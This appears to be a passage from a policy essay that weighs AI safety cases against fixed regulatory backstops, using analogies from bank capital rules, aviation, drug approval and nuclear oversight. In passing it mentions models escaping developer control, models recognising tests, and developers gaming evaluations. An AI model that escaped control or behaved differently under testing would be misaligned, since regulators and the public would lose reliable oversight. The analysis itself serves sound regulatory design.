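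But withdrawing a model doesn't recover stolen weights or make a user forget how to produce a pathogen. Carpenter and Ezell, who generally want regulators to learn by experiment, accept that the most severe harms could leave society in a position that is hard to escape. The objection narrows the case for a backstop to dangers such as pathogens, published weights and models that escape their developer's control, since regulators can deal with most other faults after release.

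Critics of fixed rules mostly attack the last premise. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that a guardrail works on a road because it doesn't move, and that the regulatory equivalent is unrealistic for AI. They prefer a "leash", a flexible duty on each company to manage its own risks. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, gives the great variety of AI systems as their reason.

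Variety matters less for some rules than for others. Stolen weights are dangerous whether the model is a chatbot or a coding agent, so one security rule can cover both. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) also supports Haldane's case for simple rules. It found that simple methods for setting banks' capital sometimes outperformed complex ones, especially where data were limited or extreme losses were relatively common. Both conditions probably apply to frontier AI. But Aikman and colleagues could test simple indicators against banks that had failed in the financial crisis, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes for testing AI rules.

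### When a backstop is worth its cost

A hypothetical example illustrates what the drawbacks of a backstop depend on. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are unsafe, and that review passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones, or about 90 safe models and one unsafe model. Of the models that pass, the backstop then stops 80% of the unsafe ones and needlessly restricts 10% of the safe ones.

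On average, the backstop prevents 0.8 unsafe releases and wrongly restricts about nine safe models. If *U* is the cost of an unsafe release and *R* the cost of a wrongful restriction, the backstop is worth having when

0.8 × *U* > 9.025 × *R*,

which means that an unsafe release must cost more than about 11 times as much as a wrongful restriction. The table shows how this figure changes if developers game the review, or if the backstop misses the same dangers as the review.

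| Situation | Unsafe models that pass review | Unsafe models the backstop stops | Safe models it restricts | An unsafe release must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 | 0.8 | 9 | 11 wrongful restrictions |
| Gaming lets 60% of unsafe models through | 3 | 2.4 | 9 | Just under 4 |
| Backstop stops only 20% of the unsafe models that passed | 1 | 0.2 | 9 | 45 |
| Both problems at once | 3 | 0.6 | 9 | 15 |

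Gaming makes the backstop more valuable because more unsafe models reach it, while a regulator that improved its reviews would need the backstop less. The estimate also depends on how many models are unsafe. If only one model in 100 is unsafe and the rest of the original example is unchanged, an unsafe release must do about 59 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction for the backstop to be worthwhile.

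A backstop is much less useful if it misses the same problems as the review. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI models behave safely and tentatively concluded that many of them share ways of failing.

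If weak testing made a model's safety case wrong, a legal backstop that applies only above a certain score on the same test will probably miss that model too. A cap on the number of users in the first month doesn't depend on the test, so it still limits the damage.

The cost of a wrongful restriction depends on what the backstop does. Under the original figures, a filter that costs a harmless model's developer and users $10 million is justified if an unsafe release would cost more than about $113 million on average. If the backstop blocks the model and society loses $5 billion in benefits, that average would have to exceed about $56 billion. Most unsafe releases might do no harm, and if only one in 100 caused any, that one would have to cost 100 times as much. Supporters of a backstop can therefore justify filters and secure weights much more easily than bans.

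### The argument for relying on safety cases

Opponents of a fixed backstop think a regulator should set the goal and make developers argue that they have met it, without imposing fixed requirements. They say that developers know their systems best, rules go out of date, and a duty to argue for safety rewards better methods.

Developers do have the knowledge. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, give them unrestricted access to models and pay far more than universities can. But developers know more about how they trained a model than about how somebody might make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and government specialists may know more about those threats. A company can also keep unwelcome knowledge to itself.

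Supporters of safety cases can reply that a safety case discloses some of that knowledge, whereas a company that only has to follow a rule doesn't have to explain anything. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could learn from safety cases even without the power to block a release. They also warn that regulators who only review companies' arguments may develop less expertise of their own. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to have them provide the evidence, but it doesn't follow that their evidence should be enough to remove every safeguard.

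The history of aviation supports the claim that rules go out of date. Touzet and colleagues describe how, from the late 1990s, aviation regulators moved away from relying on compliance with design rules because it did not prevent accidents in which human and organisational failures combined. Manufacturers now have to look for hazards themselves and estimate the risks. But regulators kept some strict rules. For example, an aircraft must still be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is.

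A rule about aircraft engines stays useful for a long time because aircraft still take off in much the same way. AI changes faster, and even a rule that requires a result, such as a maximum miss rate for a filter, contains a number chosen for today's models. An old rule may do little harm if developers also have to make a safety case, since they would still have to address newer dangers. It is a bigger problem if it forces companies to keep an obsolete safeguard that makes models less useful, or if legislators mistake it for adequate protection.

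The claim about better methods is probably the strongest of the three. A company gains nothing from inventing a better security technique if the law specifies which one to use, but if the law lets the company choose, a cheaper or more effective technique can get its model approved sooner. Carpenter and Ezell add that a company has a reason to do more testing than it otherwise would when the regulator's standard is higher than its own.

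A developer can gain approval by making a persuasive argument, whether or not the method behind it works, just as banks benefited from making low estimates of risk under capital rules. Regulators could reduce this problem by checking predictions after release. For instance, Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers who predict how often a model will refuse harmful requests should track the actual rate. If a developer predicted 99% and the rate was 90%, a regulator would have good reason to distrust its next prediction. This works for events that happen often enough to count, but regulators couldn't use it to check a predicted one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe.

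### Principles first, rules later

Buhl et al. and Schuett et al. both concluded in 2024 that conditions in frontier AI favoured flexible regulation. Experts didn't know which specific measures would make models safe enough, regulators knew less than companies, and the few companies at the frontier could bear the cost and uncertainty of a less specific law. Neither team was confident that safety cases would be harder to game than rules.

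They also found that political influence could weaken either a fixed rule or a review. Companies might find it easier to lobby against a new rule than to influence a review. But reviews involve more judgement, which gives officials more room to favour a company, and outsiders may not be able to read the safety case. A published rule is usually short and clear enough for outsiders to see whether officials are enforcing it.

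Schuett and colleagues therefore proposed starting with broad principles and close oversight, then adding more specific rules as regulators learned what worked. They recommended that regulators build expertise quickly and suggested that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. They would accept specific rules sooner where good safety measures already existed, where outsiders could improve those measures as well as the companies could, or where legal certainty was especially important.

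A principles-based law can include a fixed backstop from the beginning. It could require every developer to keep its weights secure against skilled criminals, with no exemptions, while letting developers choose how. The argument for waiting is much weaker for duties whose purpose is already clear than for detailed instructions that may turn out to be wrong.

A plan to add rules later also needs someone to decide when regulators know enough. Companies can always point to something that still needs study, and Europe's repeated delays to the output floor suggest that governments may agree with them. Legislators could avoid an indefinite wait by setting a date on which a basic rule takes effect unless the regulator publishes a better one. American nuclear regulation instead started with specific rules and later allowed the use of risk estimates. That order makes more sense where one early mistake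 could be catastrophic, though it may delay useful technology.

Buhl and colleagues think that no one should rely on AI safety cases until the methods are more robust, and that developers should hold back sufficiently advanced models until they can make an adequate case for them. A regulator that followed this advice strictly would refuse more models than one that only required filters and secure weights. The backstop matters when the regulator accepts a safety case that it should have rejected.

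### Doubts about an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. A law requiring approved safety cases would work much like this, and the MONITOR Act would introduce something similar for AI. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions that make approval regulation work for medicines exist in AI.

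A medicine is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, but developers and their customers can change an AI model through further training or new tools. The regulator therefore has to decide when a modified model needs a new approval. An unapproved medicine usually harms no one while it is in storage, but an unapproved model can do harm if someone steals it or the developer's staff use it internally.

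Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and researchers have decades of experience measuring the damage. Trials can include enough patients to estimate how common it is. With frontier AI, experts may be unable to estimate the probability of a known danger, and there may be other dangers no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle.

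Enforcement is difficult even for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. AI companies produce less standardised records than drug companies, and a developer could move to a country with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The FDA's approval system took decades to develop. Under a 1906 law, the US government could remove most dangerous medicines only after they went on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their medicines worked until 1962. European countries once had looser rules but later moved towards the American standard, so competition between countries doesn't always weaken regulation.

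*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States could legally adopt such a system, even if the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers language models, because an approval process gives developers procedural safeguards. Under the system it describes, developers would make a safety case before development begins, which would help with the danger from models that never reach the market. Even if the system is lawful, it could still approve models it should reject.

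The difficulty of measuring risk is a stronger argument against approval than against a backstop, because a regulator can require a company to secure its model weights without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But under a backstop, officials still have to inspect the company, deal with developers abroad and decide whether the rules cover a modified model.

### How far the Basel comparison holds

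Bank regulation provides good evidence about incentives, but AI regulators can't copy the output floor directly. The floor compares a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets with the regulator's figure for the same bank, and both are in the same currency. AI has no equivalent unit for danger, so a score 27.5% lower on a hacking test does not mean 27.5% less danger.

Touzet and colleagues say that a capability score belongs among the inputs to a risk model, and that the output should describe how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. They cite a formula for the likelihood:

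P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose a developer's tests make it 90% sure that a model has a dangerous capability. If it estimates a 1% chance that someone will seriously misuse the capability and a 5% chance that the misuse will succeed, the chance of harm is 0.045%. A reviewer who accepts the same test results but puts the chance of misuse at 10% gets 0.45%. Under a standardised approach, the regulator would have to supply the probabilities of misuse and success, much as the Basel rules give some banks values for the loss after a default.

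Researchers have begun to estimate such values. In a 2025 study by Murray, described by Touzet and colleagues, cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, then estimated how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of a real attack. This turns a test score into a probability, but one based on expert opinion. A regulator could use these estimates to compare models even if they weren't yet accurate enough to set a floor.

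Checking the estimates against real losses would take far too long. Suppose 50 frontier models are in use, and each has a one in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, but developers put the chance at one in 10,000. There would still be about a 61% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so the tenfold error would probably remain hidden. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem with individual banks' safest borrowers, but researchers could combine data on thousands of loans. Near misses would give AI regulators more data, although their connection to catastrophes is uncertain.

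Capital also absorbs losses that the bank failed to predict, which an AI safeguard can't do. Money can compensate some victims of an AI disaster, but it cannot reverse a pandemic, so an AI backstop has to prevent harm or limit its spread. An AI backstop is also harder to adjust, because a bank can hold a little more capital and keep lending, while a restriction on a model may shut out some users completely.

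*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows a different part of the Basel rules, the buffers that protect the financial system as a whole. It proposes an early warning system for risks that build up across many models and companies. This addresses a real gap, because decisions about single models could miss that ten companies all depend on the same flawed monitoring method. But quantitative buffers also need a reliable measure of risk, so they don't solve the problem of units.

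Banks had much better data than AI developers have and still underestimated their risks, which strengthens the case for having some backstop. But the lack of data also makes it harder to set the backstop at the right level, and that level can't be inferred from the 72.5% floor used in banking.

### Testing the same model in several laboratories

Regulators could adapt the exercise in which 32 banking groups assessed the same hypothetical loans. Several independent teams would assess one AI model with the same tools, time and computing budget. If their results differed widely, reviewers would know that any single team's result depended heavily on its methods.

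The exercise could also reveal a biased developer. Suppose the developer's team and four outside teams are equally skilled and their scores differ only by chance. The developer would have the lowest score on any one model 20% of the time, but on four models in a row only 0.16% of the time. Consistently low scores would be especially suspicious from the team that knows the model best. The regulator would have to use results the developer had already submitted, because a company that knew about the comparison could try harder than usual.

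An open model that none of the teams had built would be a better counterpart to the hypothetical loans, because no team would gain from a low score. The regulator could compare how each company tested that model with how it tested its own. If a company reported a score 3 percentage points above the outside average for the open model but 15 points below the outside average for its own model, a lack of skill would be an unlikely explanation. This resembles the comparison between German banks' estimates that affected their capital and those that did not.

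Agreement between the teams would be less informative, because they might all use the same weak tests or the model might recognise every test. Independent teams could therefore do part of what the banks' exercise did, exposing inconsistent methods and some kinds of gaming, but they couldn't confirm that the risk of a catastrophe was low.

### Ways to combine the approaches

The main ways to combine safety cases with backstops differ in how much the developer's evidence can change.

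| Design | What the developer's evidence can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safeguards for every covered model, with a safety case on top | Anything above the minimum | The minimum may be too low or become outdated |
| Fixed limits for the worst harms and safety cases for the rest | How the developer manages the less severe harms | Someone has to decide which harms belong in which group |
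| Stricter review in stages | Whether the developer may proceed, once approval is compulsory | Governments may never reach the later stages |
| Fixed rules with quick exemptions | Whether a rule applies to a particular model | Exemptions may become the normal route |
| Backstop that relaxes after a delay or outside review | When and how far the restriction ends | Reviewers may repeat the developer's mistakes |

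Touzet and colleagues recommend dividing the work by severity. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probability estimates. At one extreme, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them. It uses them only for matters such as new battery technology. Finance relies mainly on probability estimates and uses stress tests as a fixed check.

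For the most severe AI risks, Touzet and colleagues want proof that the harm cannot happen, but they acknowledge that developers can't yet provide it. Nobody can list every way in which a general-purpose model might fail, a model may find a way around a safety rule, and researchers can't directly test some disasters, such as a permanent loss of control. They therefore want more research into provably safe AI systems. Regulators can adopt a backstop before that research is finished, because a cap on access or a waiting period can reduce harm without guaranteeing safety.

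*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual approach. Companies would first notify the government before large training runs, later submit a risk assessment or safety case, and perhaps eventually need approval. This would give officials time to learn but little protection against a dangerous model that arrived early. Requiring companies to secure their model weights from the first stage would reduce that danger without demanding much expertise from the government.

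Exemptions can make a crude rule less burdensome. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that regulators with enough technical knowledge could grant them quickly, but warns that this has its own difficulties. An exemption makes sense for a weather model that crosses a compute threshold but plainly can't help anyone build a weapon. It is riskier for a general-purpose model just below the level of capability considered dangerous, because the company then has the most to gain from a favourable test.

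A backstop that can be relaxed on strong evidence is a compromise between a fixed rule and a safety case. It stays fixed for a set period, or until someone other than the developer has checked the evidence. In the original example, suppose outside reviewers would clear half of the nine wrongly restricted safe models, but also 10% of the unsafe models that the backstop had stopped. They would clear about 4.5 safe models and 0.08 unsafe ones, so allowing exemptions is worthwhile unless an unsafe release does more than about 56 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction.

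If the reviewers relied on the developer's tests, they might exempt half of the unsafe models too. Exemptions would then be worthwhile only if an unsafe release did less than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction, and in that case the backstop itself would not be worth having. The reviewers therefore need to run different tests from the developer's, with enough access to find what the developer missed.

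A delay can help even without a formal exemption. Suppose the restriction lasts for three months of a model's 12-month useful life and ends automatically unless outside testers find a danger. If they find one in half of the unsafe models the backstop stopped, it prevents 0.4 unsafe releases, and each wrongful restriction does only a quarter as much harm. The backstop is then worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about six times as much harm as a full-length wrongful restriction, compared with 11 times for the permanent backstop. If the testers find little in those three months, this advantage disappears.

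Delay also weakens the incentive to submit misleading evidence. Unlike a bank that understated its trading risk, a developer that has to wait for outside testing gets no immediate benefit from a misleading safety case, and the testers may discover that it is misleading before the restriction ends.

The regulator should be most willing to relax restrictions it can reimpose. If it lets a developer move from 1,000 vetted customers to 100,000 and then discovers a problem, it can order the company to reduce access. It can't withdraw access once the developer has published the weights, so a favourable outside review is a much weaker reason to allow publication than to allow more customers.
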